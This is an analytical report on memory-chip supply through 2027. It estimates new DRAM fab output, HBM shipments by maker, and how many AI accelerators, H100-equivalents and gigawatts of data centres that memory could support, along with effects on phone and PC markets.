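Apart from New York's delay, every change in the table since late 2025 has brought a date forward. In September 2025, Micron still expected ID1's first wafers in the second half of 2027, but three months later it moved the date to mid-2027. These gains could still be lost, because most of the dates are in the future and a project can easily lose a few months between the finished shell and the first sale. High prices have made builders hurry, but so far this has saved only about three to six months per project.

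### Why a mid-2027 opening adds little in 2027

Suppose, for illustration, that a fab starts its first production wafers in July 2027 and raises the rate evenly to 100,000 a month over 18 months. By the end of 2027 it is starting about 33,000 wafers a month, and it has averaged half that rate since July. It therefore starts about 100,000 wafers in 2027, or 8% of the 1.2 million it can start in a year at full capacity.

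For any even ramp that is still in progress, the formula is:

**wafers started so far = full monthly rate × (months since the start)² ÷ (2 × length of the ramp in months)**

Because cumulative wafer starts grow with the square of time, the first months add very little. The same fab has started only 25,000 wafers after three months and 400,000 after twelve.

Those wafers then have to become chips. If processing takes three months, ordinary DRAM needs another month for packaging and testing, and HBM needs two months for stacking and testing, the fab's output looks like this:

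| | 2027 | 2028 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wafers started | 100,000 | 800,000 |
| Wafers finished as ordinary DRAM | 11,000 | 533,000 |
| Wafers finished as HBM | 3,000 | 467,000 |

Only 3% of the wafers started in 2027 would become finished HBM that year, even if customers approved the new line immediately. If approval took three months, the fab would ship no HBM in 2027.

For an accelerator the deadline is earlier still, because the HBM stacks have to go through advanced packaging. In Epoch AI's early method, packaging came about eight weeks before shipment. With five months for HBM and two more for the accelerator, a DRAM wafer has to be started by the end of May 2027 to be part of a chip delivered that year. ID1's first wafers, due in mid-2027, might barely meet that deadline, but Micron's engineers need those wafers to adjust the tools.

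The same arithmetic can be used to estimate the effect of ID1's change of date. If the illustrative fab had opened in October instead of July, it would have started 25,000 wafers in 2027 and 600,000 in 2028. Opening a quarter earlier adds 75,000 wafers in 2027 and 200,000 in 2028, so moving up a fab's 2027 opening mostly increases supply in 2028.

Treating the start of operations as full production causes the largest error for Y1. SK hynix expects the first three phases to begin operating in 2027, with a combined capacity of 150,000 wafers a month. Full production from October would yield 450,000 wafers that year, while an 18-month ramp from the same date would yield 37,500, a twelfth as many.

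### Faster ways to get wafers

A maker that already has a building can get wafers sooner. The quickest way is to install more tools in unused cleanroom space, but little is left. According to EMSNow's *Micron Reveals Three Culprits Behind Memory Crunch*, a republished TrendForce article about Micron's December 2025 results, only Samsung and SK hynix could expand their lines, and only modestly. Micron would have to wait for its ID1 fab.

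Micron also bought Tongluo, closing the deal in March 2026. It expects sizeable shipments from the existing fab in mid-2027, around when ID1 produces its first wafers. Because a fab's first shipments come after its first wafers, Tongluo should contribute more than ID1 in 2027, even if it is the smaller fab. Memory makers can't make many more such purchases, because few companies have a modern fab they are willing to sell.

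Makers can also convert lines that produce something else. Micron said in June 2026 that suppliers were moving cleanroom space from NAND flash memory to DRAM. Samsung is also converting lines at Pyeongtaek to memory. DRAM and NAND lines use many of the same kinds of tools in different proportions, so converting a line avoids years of construction but still requires new equipment.

If DRAM needs 25% more floor space per wafer, a NAND line that processes 40,000 wafers a month could process 32,000 DRAM wafers a month after conversion (the 25% and the 40,000 are illustrative). If it ran at that rate from July 2027, it would start 192,000 wafers in the second half of the year, almost twice as many as the new fab in the earlier example. But conversion would reduce the supply of NAND, which Micron says is also short, and that limits how much capacity makers will want to convert.

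Moving production to a newer node yields more bits from the same number of wafers. EMSNow reported that Samsung planned to convert 30–40% of its 1a capacity to 1b for ordinary memory. Samsung announced a gain of up to 20% for 1b, so the conversion would raise the output of its original 1a capacity by at most 6–8%. Across the industry, node changes will probably add more bits in 2027 than new wafers will, given an average gain of 10–15%.

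New packaging plants let a company turn more of its DRAM wafers into HBM, but they don't produce wafers, so announcements about them are easy to misread as new wafer supply. Micron expects its packaging plant in Singapore to contribute to its HBM output from the first half of 2027. SK hynix is spending 19 trillion won ($13 billion) on a packaging plant in Cheongju, which it plans to complete at the end of 2027.

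### How many wafers 2027 could gain

Adding up the main projects gives a rough idea of how many more wafers the three makers could start in 2027 than in 2026. The table takes the rate for M15X from its reported plan, but the other rates and all the ramps are illustrative.

| Source | Assumed production | Extra wafers started in 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| M15X | rises evenly from 10,000 to 80,000 a month during 2026, then stays there | 420,000 |
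| New tools at P4 | rise evenly from zero to 60,000 a month during 2026, then stay there | 360,000 |
| Tongluo | starts in March 2027, rises to 50,000 a month over 18 months | 139,000 |
| ID1 | starts in July 2027, rises to 100,000 a month over 18 months | 100,000 |
| Y1 | starts in October 2027, rises to 150,000 a month over 18 months | 38,000 |
| Total | | about 1.06 million |

The two new buildings, ID1 and Y1, supply only 13% of the total. Nearly three-quarters comes from tools that SK hynix and Samsung planned to install in 2026, whose first full year of operation will be 2027. A 2027 estimate therefore depends most on whether M15X and P4 reached their targets by the end of 2026. Progress at the big construction sites matters more for later years.

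A million wafers is 3.9% or 5.6% of the industry's yearly output, depending on the estimate of industry size. The lower share uses the 2.25 million wafers a month implied by CSIS. The higher share uses a forecast from SEMI, the association of chip-equipment makers, which expected DRAM capacity to grow 4.8% a year and reach about 2 million wafers a month in 2030, according to SemiWiki. That implies about 1.6 million a month in 2025. The two totals probably cover different sets of fabs.

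SEMI's forecast also looks low next to the construction plans. It implies about 420,000 more wafers a month in 2030 than in 2025. Y1 has room for 300,000 and Samsung's new space for 150,000, not counting Micron's fabs. Either the makers will close a lot of old capacity, or they will fill the new buildings slowly, or SEMI was too cautious in February 2026.

The sum leaves out NAND conversions and every maker outside the top three. CXMT is the main omission, since its share of DRAM revenue nearly doubled in a year. For total wafer growth to reach 8%, the figure used earlier to illustrate bit growth, these sources would have to supply an average of 40,000 to 90,000 wafers a month, depending on which industry total is right. That seems possible, so 4–8% is a reasonable range for 2027.

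Micron is more optimistic about total supply. It expects industry DRAM bit shipments to grow by a percentage in the low 20s in both 2027 and 2028, according to Evertiq's report on its results. With 8% more wafers and TrendForce's shift towards HBM, growth of 22% would require an average node gain of about 20%, well above the 10–15% that seems likely. A memory seller has no obvious reason to exaggerate future supply, so the forecast deserves some weight. It may include line conversions that outsiders can't see, or be based on HBM taking fewer wafers than TrendForce expects.

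### What slows construction

Micron says new fabs take so long because of long construction times everywhere, a shortage of workers with critical trade skills, complicated regulation including permits, and the need for better energy infrastructure. In December 2025 it also said that cleanrooms were taking longer to build in every region. Micron benefits when customers believe this, but its own projects provide some evidence for it.

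Permits have mattered most in New York, where Micron announced its project in 2022. By September 2025 it had finished only the initial phases of the environmental study, and it was still securing permits that December. ID1 will produce wafers about three years before the New York site does. Permits no longer limit the fabs that could open in 2027, because those have been under construction for years.

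Labour affects both the construction of a fab and its operation. Builders need electricians, pipefitters and other skilled workers, and Samsung is bringing tens of thousands of workers to Pyeongtaek to build P5. If several companies build in the same region at once, they compete for the same crews, so speeding up one fab can slow another. The finished fab needs technicians to run it. In Albany, ten people are training for the kind of jobs that Micron's New York fab will offer from 2030. A large fab needs far more technicians than that, but Micron has more than three years to find them.

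A fab needs power before its tools can run. Cleanroom air systems run continuously, and a large fab can need new substations and transmission lines that a utility has to plan years ahead. Micron names energy as a constraint but does not say how much time it adds at any site, so it is hard to tell whether power has delayed a memory fab or only added to the work of building one.

Once the building is ready, the supply of tools limits output. The hardest tools to obtain are EUV lithography machines, which only ASML makes. In June 2026 Micron announced a multi-year supply agreement with ASML, which suggests that Micron sees a risk of running short. The agreement may also leave fewer machines for other buyers. Micron expects the newest EUV tools to save cleanroom space, which would let each building produce more wafers.

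Companies can install equipment faster when they make it a priority. Micron said it installed the first EUV tool at its Japanese fab faster than any such tool had been installed before. In December 2025 it was also ordering equipment earlier and speeding up installation to raise its 2026 output. These efforts can save weeks or months, mainly in fabs that already have space, but they can't make up for a building that doesn't exist yet.

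The makers' lists of what can delay a fab leave out their own caution. Samsung stopped work on P5 when memory prices fell and resumed it only in 2026. Had it continued, the fab might have been producing during the present shortage. Micron likewise promises investors that it will adjust its supply plans to the market. Companies that have sold memory at a loss have good reason to fear overbuilding, so construction schedules also depend on prices staying high.

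### What capital spending reveals

SK hynix, Samsung and Micron can afford to build new memory factories. SK hynix more than doubled its cash in 2025, to 34.9 trillion won, and Samsung had 126.9 trillion. Micron generated $33.2 billion of free cash flow in the quarter that ended in early September 2026. More money would add little to the supply of wafers in 2027.

Micron raised its spending plan for fiscal 2026 from $18 billion to $20 billion in December 2025, then to more than $25 billion in March 2026. It expects to spend about $25 billion in the first half of fiscal 2027 and more in the second, so the year's total should exceed $50 billion. According to Chen, Micron also raised its planned investment in the United States to more than $250 billion through 2035, aiming to make 40% of its DRAM there.

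These spending totals are poor guides to near-term output unless they separate buildings from tools. Adding tools to an existing cleanroom can increase wafer output within a year, while a new building takes two or three years to do so. Micron said in March that its construction spending would grow faster than its equipment spending in both fiscal 2026 and fiscal 2027. It expected to spend over $10 billion more on construction in fiscal 2027 than in fiscal 2026.

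Spending in South Korea has a similar pattern. SEMI expected total investment in chip fabs there, including logic fabs, to rise from $27 billion in 2025 to $35 billion in 2026 and $38 billion in 2027, then dip to $37 billion in 2028. Much of the money Samsung and SK hynix were spending in early 2026 went into infrastructure and packaging, and analysts expected it to do little to ease the memory shortage before the second half of 2027.

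A sharp rise in tool orders for M15X, P4 or Tongluo would be the best sign that 2027 supply could exceed these estimates. Micron's latest increase will take longer to add supply because it is mainly for cleanrooms that will open from late 2028.

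## How many AI chips the memory supply allows through 2027

HBM shipments should be enough for about 15 million accelerators in 2026 and 16 million in 2027, assuming an average of 288 GB per accelerator in 2026 and 400 GB in 2027. The 400 GB figure is illustrative, and the estimate depends on it more than on any other number. HBM shipments rise by about half between the two years, but most of the increase goes into giving each accelerator more memory. Computing power still grows much faster than the number of chips.

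### HBM shipments by maker

Digital Citizen's *Commodity DRAM Supply Could Fall Sharply in 2027 as HBM Demand Expands* forecasts HBM shipments for the two largest makers: 12 billion gigabytes in 2026 and 20 billion in 2027 for Samsung, and 18 billion and 24 billion for SK hynix. The article names no analyst or company as the source of these numbers. The unit must be wrong, because the numbers only make sense as gigabits, which are an eighth as large.

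The forecast of 12 billion cannot be in gigabytes, because Samsung's wafers could not hold that much memory. Samsung's 2026 capacity is 180,000 HBM wafers a month, or 2.16 million for the year, so 12 billion gigabytes would require about 5,600 GB per wafer. An HBM4 wafer holds only about 1,830 GB even if every die works. If the forecast is in gigabits, it works out to about 690 GB per wafer, which is believable for a product with heavy manufacturing losses.

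Prices lead to the same conclusion. TrendForce told a Goldman Sachs webinar in October 2026 that HBM would cost an average of $3.70 per gigabit in 2027. At that price, 44 billion gigabytes would cost $1.3 trillion, more than the $1.15 trillion that TrendForce expects from all DRAM that year. The published account of the webinar also mixes up gigabits and gigabytes. GMT8 Press' *Samsung Electronics' HBM shipments in 2026 are expected to exceed 100 billion* (2026) uses the right unit, but its headline has an extra zero. Its text puts Samsung's 2026 shipments at over 10 billion gigabits.

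TrendForce's webinar figures also allow an estimate of total HBM supply. TrendForce expects the average HBM price to rise 122% in 2027 and HBM revenue to rise more than 230%, to over $200 billion. At $3.70 per gigabit, $200 billion corresponds to 54 billion gigabits in 2027. Working back from that with the two growth rates gives about 36 billion for 2026.

| HBM shipments, billion gigabits | 2026 | 2027 | Growth |
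| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Samsung, from Digital Citizen | 12 | 20 | 67% |
| SK hynix, from Digital Citizen | 18 | 24 | 33% |
| Samsung and SK hynix | 30 | 44 | 47% |
| All makers, implied by TrendForce | 36 | 54 | 49% |

Micron accounts for most of the difference between the last two rows. The difference is 18–19% of the total in both years, close to Micron's 18% share of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026. The unattributed forecast therefore looks sound, although it may itself come from TrendForce, in which case the agreement is little evidence that it is right.

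Forecasts for single makers are less stable than the total. In June, TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) sharply lowered its forecast of SK hynix's HBM4 shipments for the year. Technical problems had delayed mass production to the third quarter, and SK hynix had moved the capacity to DDR5 and low-power DRAM. TrendForce raised its forecast for Samsung at the same time. Samsung aims to double its HBM shipments in 2027, which would bring them to 24 billion gigabits instead of the forecast 20 billion. *Samsung could become HBM market share leader in 2027* (Chen, 2026) reports that Samsung could overtake SK hynix that year. On the forecasts in the table, Samsung would still ship fewer bits than SK hynix, but it could lead in revenue if it sold more of the expensive HBM4.

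### What the forecast assumes about wafers

The two Korean makers' 47% growth has to come from more HBM wafers, more finished memory per wafer, or both. Samsung's output should rise from 180,000 to 250,000 wafers a month. If SK hynix goes from 200,000 to an average of 230,000, halfway to its planned capacity for the end of 2027, the two makers together will process 26% more wafers. The rest of the growth requires 16% more finished memory from each wafer, up from about 820 GB to 950 GB.

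That improvement is plausible. Yields should rise, and 卜 reports that the HBM4 family, which Samsung builds on its newest node, should grow from about 40% of Samsung's HBM shipments in 2026 to about 80% in 2027. But newer HBM also has a higher trade ratio, which pushes output per wafer down. If output per wafer didn't improve, total HBM shipments in 2027 would be about 47 billion gigabits instead of 54 billion.

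New wafer capacity looks sufficient for HBM. TrendForce said in a webinar that each Korean maker could add capacity for 80,000–100,000 DRAM wafers a month in 2027, and that Samsung would use most of its new capacity for HBM. TrendForce also expected no effective relief from the DRAM shortage before 2028. The shortage could continue despite the new capacity because HBM can take most of the added wafers, leaving ordinary DRAM to grow mainly through moves to newer process nodes.

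### How much memory an accelerator carries

The table lists the main accelerators of the four large US designers. The GB200 and GB300 figures are rack totals from Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), divided by the 72 GPUs in each rack. The other figures are the designers' stated specifications, which can still change for chips that have not shipped in volume.

| Designer | Accelerator | HBM (GB) | Bandwidth (TB a second) |
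| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia | H100 | 80 | 3.4 |
| Nvidia | H200 | 141 | 4.8 |
| Nvidia | GB200 | 186 | 8 |
| Nvidia | GB300 | 288 | 8 |
| Nvidia | Rubin | 288 | 22 |
| Google | Ironwood | 192 | 7.4 |
| AMD | MI355X | 288 | 8 |
| AMD | MI455X | 432 | 19.6 |
| Amazon | Trainium3 | 144 | 4.9 |

Nvidia's Rubin Ultra could change the 2027 average more than any chip in the table. Nvidia first announced it with about 1,000 GB of memory but is now reconsidering its memory configuration. Wang (2026) reports in *Samsung, SK Hynix eye 2Q27 shipments of 8-layer HBM4 to Nvidia* that the two companies aim to begin volume shipments of eight-layer HBM4 in the second quarter of 2027. At 3 GB per die, an eight-layer stack holds 24 GB and a twelve-layer stack holds 36 GB.

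An average of 288 GB per accelerator is reasonable for 2026 but probably a little high, because Google's and Amazon's chips carry less. Google's demand is also growing fastest among HBM buyers, according to TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2026). If 70% of HBM went into 288 GB chips and 30% into 192 GB chips (illustrative shares), the average would be 250 GB, and the same memory would supply 15% more accelerators than at 288 GB. This average is total memory divided by the number of chips. Weighting the two capacities by their shares of memory would give 259 GB, which is too high because it undercounts the smaller chips.

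The 400 GB average for 2027 assumes that many buyers move to chips with 432 GB or more. This average now looks high too, because Rubin has no more memory than the GB300 and Nvidia may reduce Rubin Ultra's memory. It is still useful as a case in which memory per chip keeps growing at roughly its past pace.

### From memory to accelerators

For Samsung and SK hynix alone, output of 30 billion gigabits is 3.75 billion GB, enough for 13.0 million accelerators at 288 GB each. Their 2027 output of 44 billion gigabits is 5.5 billion GB, enough for 13.8 million at 400 GB each. Memory output rises 47%, but the number of accelerators rises only 6% because each one uses more memory.

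A full estimate adds Micron and subtracts the stacks lost in advanced packaging. (Shipment forecasts already exclude the memory makers' own losses.) The next table uses a packaging yield of 95%. It sorts accelerators into two classes, with illustrative values for each:

- A Blackwell-class accelerator, such as the GB300, equals 2.5 H100s in computing power and has 8 TB a second of bandwidth.
- A Rubin-class accelerator equals 8 H100s and has 22 TB a second.

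Rubin-class chips make up 5% of accelerators in 2026 and 45% in 2027. Nvidia reported its first Rubin revenue only in the quarter ending in October 2026, so the 2026 share has to be small. TrendForce expects HBM4 to make up about half of HBM shipments in 2027.

| | 2026 | 2027 | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HBM shipped | 4.5 billion GB | 6.8 billion GB | 49% |
| HBM in working packages | 4.3 billion GB | 6.4 billion GB | 49% |
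| HBM per accelerator | 288 GB | 400 GB | 39% |
| Accelerators | 15.0 million | 16.0 million | 7% |
| H100-equivalents per accelerator | 2.8 | 5.0 | 79% |
| Total H100-equivalents | 42 million | 80 million | 92% |
| Total bandwidth, TB a second | 130 million | 230 million | 76% |

The value of 2.5 for a Blackwell-class chip is close to Epoch AI's estimate for Google's TPUs. Josh You estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, shipped roughly 800,000 in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s, or about 2.5 H100s each.

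The totals are upper limits, counted by the year in which makers ship the memory. If accelerators leave packaging about two months after their HBM arrives, chips delivered in 2027 contain memory shipped from November 2026 to October 2027. With HBM supply growing 49% a year, those twelve months provide about 6% less memory than calendar year 2027. Applying the same delay to both years barely changes the growth rates.

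### Why computing power can grow faster than memory

New computing power equals the amount of HBM times the computing power per gigabyte of HBM. Memory makers determine how much HBM there is, and chip designers largely determine the computing power per gigabyte by choosing how many logic dies to put beside the HBM and which process to make them on.

Computing power per gigabyte of HBM fell from the H100 to the GB300. On the values above, memory per chip grew 3.6 times while computing power grew only 2.5 times, so a thousand gigabytes supported 12.5 H100-equivalents with the H100 and 8.7 with the GB300. Rubin reverses the trend because it does far more arithmetic with the same 288 GB. On the illustrative values, a thousand gigabytes then supports about 28 H100-equivalents.

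Broadcom's TPU shipments show the effect on a smaller scale. In one quarter, the number of chips shipped rose about 65% while their total computing power doubled, so the average chip was about 21% more powerful.

Bandwidth depends on the generation of HBM as well as the amount. The GB300 uses 54% more memory than the GB200 but has no more bandwidth, because the extra capacity comes from taller stacks with the same number of connections. Rubin uses HBM4 and gets 2.75 times as much bandwidth per gigabyte as the GB300.

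### Why inference feels the limit more than training

Running a trained model, called inference, has two stages. The chip first processes the whole prompt at once. It can use each weight it loads from memory for thousands of tokens, so this stage mostly uses the logic die. The chip then generates the answer one token at a time, and memory bandwidth limits the speed of this stage.

Epoch AI worked through the case of a GB200 rack running Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. Each user sends 8,000 tokens and receives 1,000. Because the rack can process new prompts while it generates earlier answers, the slower of the two resources determines the time for a group of *B* users:

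- arithmetic takes 1.5 × B milliseconds
- memory reads take 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds

With 100 users, arithmetic takes 150 milliseconds and memory reads take 919 milliseconds. Doubling the rack's memory bandwidth would therefore halve the time, but doubling its arithmetic speed wouldn't reduce it. Arithmetic becomes the limit above about 870 users, and serving more users beyond that point doesn't increase the rack's total tokens per second.

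Real racks depend on memory more than this calculation suggests. Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 test runs and found that the racks achieved about 65% of their stated arithmetic speed but only 30% of their stated bandwidth. The 30% figure partly reflects time spent moving data between GPUs. Dividing the two formulas by these percentages moves the balance point to about 4,500 users, even before counting the fixed delays that Epoch AI also found.

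Longer prompts sharply reduce chips' output. Epoch AI estimates that all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000-token prompts, but only 500 million with 128,000-token prompts. AI agents often work with long prompts because the prompts have to include documents, code and the agents' own earlier steps.

Training, like the prompt stage, processes large amounts of text in parallel, so a faster logic die helps even when memory bandwidth stays the same. Reinforcement learning is a partial exception because the model must generate answers before it can learn from them.

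For this model, bandwidth is a tighter limit than capacity. One user's cache takes about 0.28 GB at 8,000 tokens, so the rack's 13.4 TB of HBM has room for the weights and roughly 46,000 users. At 128,000 tokens, it still has room for nearly 2,900 users. Models with less compact caches need far more capacity, but the example helps explain why Nvidia might accept shorter stacks, which hold less data but keep all their connections.

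### How the estimate compares with measured growth

Epoch AI publishes several growth rates, some for the chips sold in each period and others for all the chips sold so far, and they are easy to confuse.

| Measure | Growth per year | Period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing power of newly sold chips | about 6× | 2023 |
| Computing power of newly sold chips | about 2.5× | since 2024 |
| Computing power of all chips sold so far | about 3.3× | since 2022 |
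| Computing power of all chips sold so far | 2.6× | year to mid-2026 |
| Bandwidth of all chips sold so far | 4.1× | since 2022 |
| Capacity of all chips to run AI agents | 4.6× | year to mid-2026 |

Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* gives the first two figures, and Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* gives the long-run figure for all chips. If sales keep growing 2.5 times a year, the total will eventually grow at that rate too, since recent chips make up most of it. The 2.6× figure suggests this has nearly happened, while the long-run 3.3× still includes the surge of 2023.

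These growth rates can be used to check the estimate of 42 million H100-equivalents for 2026. Epoch AI counted 1.9 million GB200 and 1.5 million GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, and estimated that they made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. At 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, that implies a world total of about 21 million. If the total grew 3.3-fold during 2025, about 15 million of it was added that year. If sales then grow 2.5-fold a year, they would add 37 million in 2026 and 93 million in 2027.

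The estimated memory limit is slightly above this trend in 2026 and about 14% below it in 2027. The shortfall is small compared with the uncertainty. Memory would allow the trend to continue through 2027 if Rubin-class chips made up 59% of accelerators instead of 45%, or if the average accelerator carried 345 GB of memory instead of 400 GB.

Adding both years to the 21 million gives about 143 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, before subtracting retired chips. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, written when the world had about 10 million, predicted 100 million by the same date. The memory shortage hasn't held supply below that forecast, although AI 2027 measures computing power slightly differently.

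Bandwidth falls further behind its past trend. Epoch AI put the combined bandwidth of all AI chips shipped since 2022, apparently through about the end of 2025, at 70 million TB a second. Adding the estimate's 130 million in 2026 and 230 million in 2027 would increase the total 2.9 times and then 2.2 times, compared with 4.1 times a year previously. The starting figure is fairly precise. Epoch AI multiplied the number of chips sold by each chip's bandwidth, and its test of different chip variants gave a 90% range of 68–75 million. The projection is less certain because it depends on the future mix of chips, and each Rubin-class accelerator has almost three times the bandwidth of a GB300.

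Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* measures growth in agent capacity with an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. Computing power grew 2.6×, so an average unit of it became about 1.8 times as useful for running agents. Rubin could bring another gain of this kind, so slower growth in memory bits need not slow the growth of inference capacity by the same amount.

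Li and Bye (2026) also start from memory supply in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*. They convert projected HBM shipments for 2025–2027 into GB300-equivalents, then multiply by the number of agents each can run. They estimate that this hardware could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using the most capable models, or about 1.9 billion using the more efficient DeepSeek V4 Pro. An agent running continuously works 168 hours a week, as much as 4.2 full-time employees, so 1.9 billion agents would work as many hours as about 8 billion full-time employees. They warn that data centre construction could delay the hardware's use.

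### How much of the slowdown memory explains

Growth in new computing power fell from about sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold afterwards. Memory cannot explain this slowdown, which came in 2024, because HBM only became the tightest limit during 2025. TSMC's packaging capacity, which was the limit in late 2024, grew about 2.6-fold that year, almost the same as computing power.

The pace of growth in 2023 was also hard to repeat. Nvidia was replacing the A100 with the H100, which does roughly three times as much 8-bit arithmetic, so selling twice as many chips would multiply the computing power sold by about six. Sales before ChatGPT's release had been small, so doubling them took far fewer factories than doubling them again in 2026 would.

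Larger memories reduced the computing power per gigabyte. If HBM had gone into chips with the H100's ratio of memory to computing power instead of the GB300's, the same memory would have supported 44% more H100-equivalents, assuming enough logic dies and packaging. Spread over three years, that is about 13% a year, which would raise growth from 2.5 times a year to about 2.8, still far below six.

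HBM shipments grew at least 1.9-fold in 2026, so growth in output wasn't especially slow. An early version of Epoch AI's component study valued the HBM for 2025's chips at $31.6 billion. TrendForce's figures imply a 2026 price of about $13 per GB, and its summer analysis has prices dipping that year, so the 2025 price was at least as high. The 2025 supply was therefore at most 2.4 billion GB. With 1.9-fold growth in shipments, sales of computing power could grow 2.5-fold if computing power per gigabyte rose about 30%.

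Memory limits AI compute more in 2027, when HBM supply grows by only 49%. The same growth in computing power would then require 68% more H100-equivalents per gigabyte. The industry can achieve that only by moving quickly to Rubin-class chips or by limiting memory per chip.

Epoch AI found signs that growth slowed further within the period since 2024, but they are not statistically significant. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, suggest that a lull between chip generations may be responsible. Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by July 2026. If growth in computing power rebounds once Epoch AI's figures include Rubin, the lull was the main cause. If growth stays low while Rubin production rises, a component shortage is the better explanation.

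### The ordinary DRAM in AI servers

Every AI server also needs ordinary DRAM for its CPUs, which prepare data and coordinate the accelerators. Nvidia's specifications for a GB300 rack include about 17 TB of low-power DRAM, or 240 GB per GPU. The Vera Rubin rack can have up to 54 TB, or 750 GB per GPU.

The increase takes a lot of wafer capacity. The table converts each GPU's memory into the amount of DDR5 that the same wafers could have provided. The conversion is based on the illustrative assumptions that HBM needs 3 times as many wafers per bit as DDR5 in the GB300 and 3.5 times as many in Rubin, and that low-power DRAM needs 1.2 times as many in both.

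| | GB300 | Rubin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HBM | 864 GB | 1,008 GB |
| Low-power DRAM | 288 GB | 900 GB |
| Total | 1,152 GB | 1,908 GB |

Rubin would use two-thirds more DRAM wafer capacity than the GB300, although it has the same amount of HBM. An estimate based on HBM alone therefore misses nearly half of Rubin's wafer demand.

The industry can still supply enough ordinary DRAM for these accelerators. If HBM averages 11% of DRAM bits in 2027, midway between TrendForce's year-end shares, total output is about 61 billion GB, of which 55 billion GB is ordinary DRAM. If Rubin's share matches the worked estimate and all accelerators use as much ordinary DRAM as Nvidia's, 16 million accelerators would need about 7.5 billion GB, or 14% of the ordinary DRAM supply. AI buyers can outbid phone and PC makers for that amount, so HBM remains the tighter limit.

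Other memory buyers face a severe shortage, however. Digital Citizen says ordinary DRAM output will grow about 15% a year in 2027 and 2028, while demand will grow about 22% a year. At those rates, if supply matched demand in 2026, demand would exceed supply by 6% in 2027 and by more than 12% in 2028. Counterpoint expects servers to account for 56% of memory revenue in 2026, up from 37% in 2025, according to Bloomingbit.

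C.K. Chang, chief executive of the memory-module maker Apacer, gave a much more alarming forecast, warning that memory makers may release only 30% as much commodity DRAM in 2027 as in 2026. That figure can't describe total output if the industry's production of ordinary DRAM is rising 15%. Digital Citizen suggests it may refer to what certain sales channels receive, which is more believable from a company that buys chips to build modules.

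### How many gigawatts of data centres memory can supply

Data centres are usually planned in gigawatts, so an estimate of chip numbers has to include the power each chip needs. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that hardware equal to 15 million H100s requires over 10 gigawatts. That is about 0.67 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, or 1.7 kilowatts for an accelerator equal to 2.5 H100s.

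At 1.7 kilowatts each, the 15 million accelerators of 2026 would need about 25 gigawatts. Newer chips use more power. If the average accelerator of 2027 draws 2.5 kilowatts (an illustrative figure), that year's 16 million would need another 40 gigawatts.

*DRAM Shortage Will Constrain AI Infrastructure Buildout Through 2027*, a summary of an analysis on Martin Alderson's website, gives a much lower estimate. It says current DRAM supply can support about 15 gigawatts of AI infrastructure, which it equates with 30 million people using AI agents, each consuming a million tokens a day. At 1.7 kilowatts per accelerator, 15 gigawatts corresponds to about 9 million accelerators and 2.6 billion GB of HBM. That is slightly more than the 2025 HBM supply and just over half the 2026 forecast. The estimate is reasonable for one year's output at roughly the 2025 rate, but too low as a limit on everything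 the industry can build through 2027.

Gigawatts are also a poor measure of how much the memory shortage limits AI compute. A data centre with a fixed power supply can run fewer powerful accelerators or more weaker ones, and the two options can need very different amounts of HBM.

### Which assumptions matter most

The table shows how the 2027 estimate changes when one assumption is varied at a time. The baseline is 16.0 million accelerators, or 80 million H100-equivalents. The low case for HBM shipments assumes no improvement in output per wafer, and the high case assumes that Samsung doubles its shipments. The other ranges are illustrative.

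The number of accelerators the memory supply allows depends most on how much memory each one uses. At 288 GB each, the supply would be enough for 22 million accelerators, but packaging capacity would probably run out first. Under the earlier illustrative assumptions, the packaging capacity forecast for the end of 2026 would allow only about 17 million a year.

| Assumption for 2027 | Range | Accelerators (million) | H100-equivalents (million) |
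| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HBM per accelerator | 500 to 288 GB | 12.8–22.3 | 64–111 |
| Rubin-class share of accelerators | 25% to 65% | 16.0 | 62–97 |
| HBM shipments | 47 to 58 billion gigabits | 13.8–17.2 | 69–86 |
| Computing power of a Rubin-class accelerator | 7 to 9 H100s | 16.0 | 73–87 |
| Packaging yield | 90% to 98% | 15.2–16.6 | 76–82 |
| Delay between HBM shipment and finished accelerator | two months to none | 15.0–16.0 | 75–80 |

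## How prices, contracts and redesign change the limit

The estimate of 16 million accelerators in 2027 isn't a fixed ceiling, because buyers and makers of memory both react to the shortage. Putting less HBM in each accelerator would have the largest effect, and could raise the number by several million if packaging allowed it. Wafers taken from phones and PCs are enough for about another million in 2027, but the HBM forecasts behind the estimate already include such shifts. Contracts mostly determine which buyers get the memory.

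### What phones and PCs give up

AI buyers have quickly outbid phone and PC makers. Global phone shipments fell 20% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, to their lowest third-quarter level since 2012, according to a Counterpoint estimate (Rojas, 2026, *Memory chip costs drive smartphone shipments to 14-year low*). PC shipments also fell 20% in twelve months (Hale, 2026, *The RAMpocalypse has led global PC shipments to drop 20 percent*).

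The market researcher IDC expects the decline to continue in 2027 and names AI data centres as the main cause. The table is based on IDC's December forecast, as reported by Gangwar (2026) in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*. Some earlier values are calculated from IDC's growth rates.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phones shipped (million) | 1,267 | 1,090 | 953 |
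| Phones under $200 (million) | 533 | 285 | 180 |
| Average phone price | $455 | $585 | $682 |
| PCs shipped (million) | 296 | 255 | 227 |

Phones under $200 account for the whole decline in shipments. Their shipments fall by 353 million in two years, while total shipments fall by 314 million. Some of those phones are still sold, but for more than $200. Losing cheap models also raises the average price, so a 50% rise in that average doesn't mean a given phone costs 50% more.

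IDC has repeatedly underestimated how far phone shipments would fall. In May, IDC (2026) expected them to fall by 1.1% in 2027, to about 1,080 million. It lowered that forecast to 1,025 million in August and 953 million in December.

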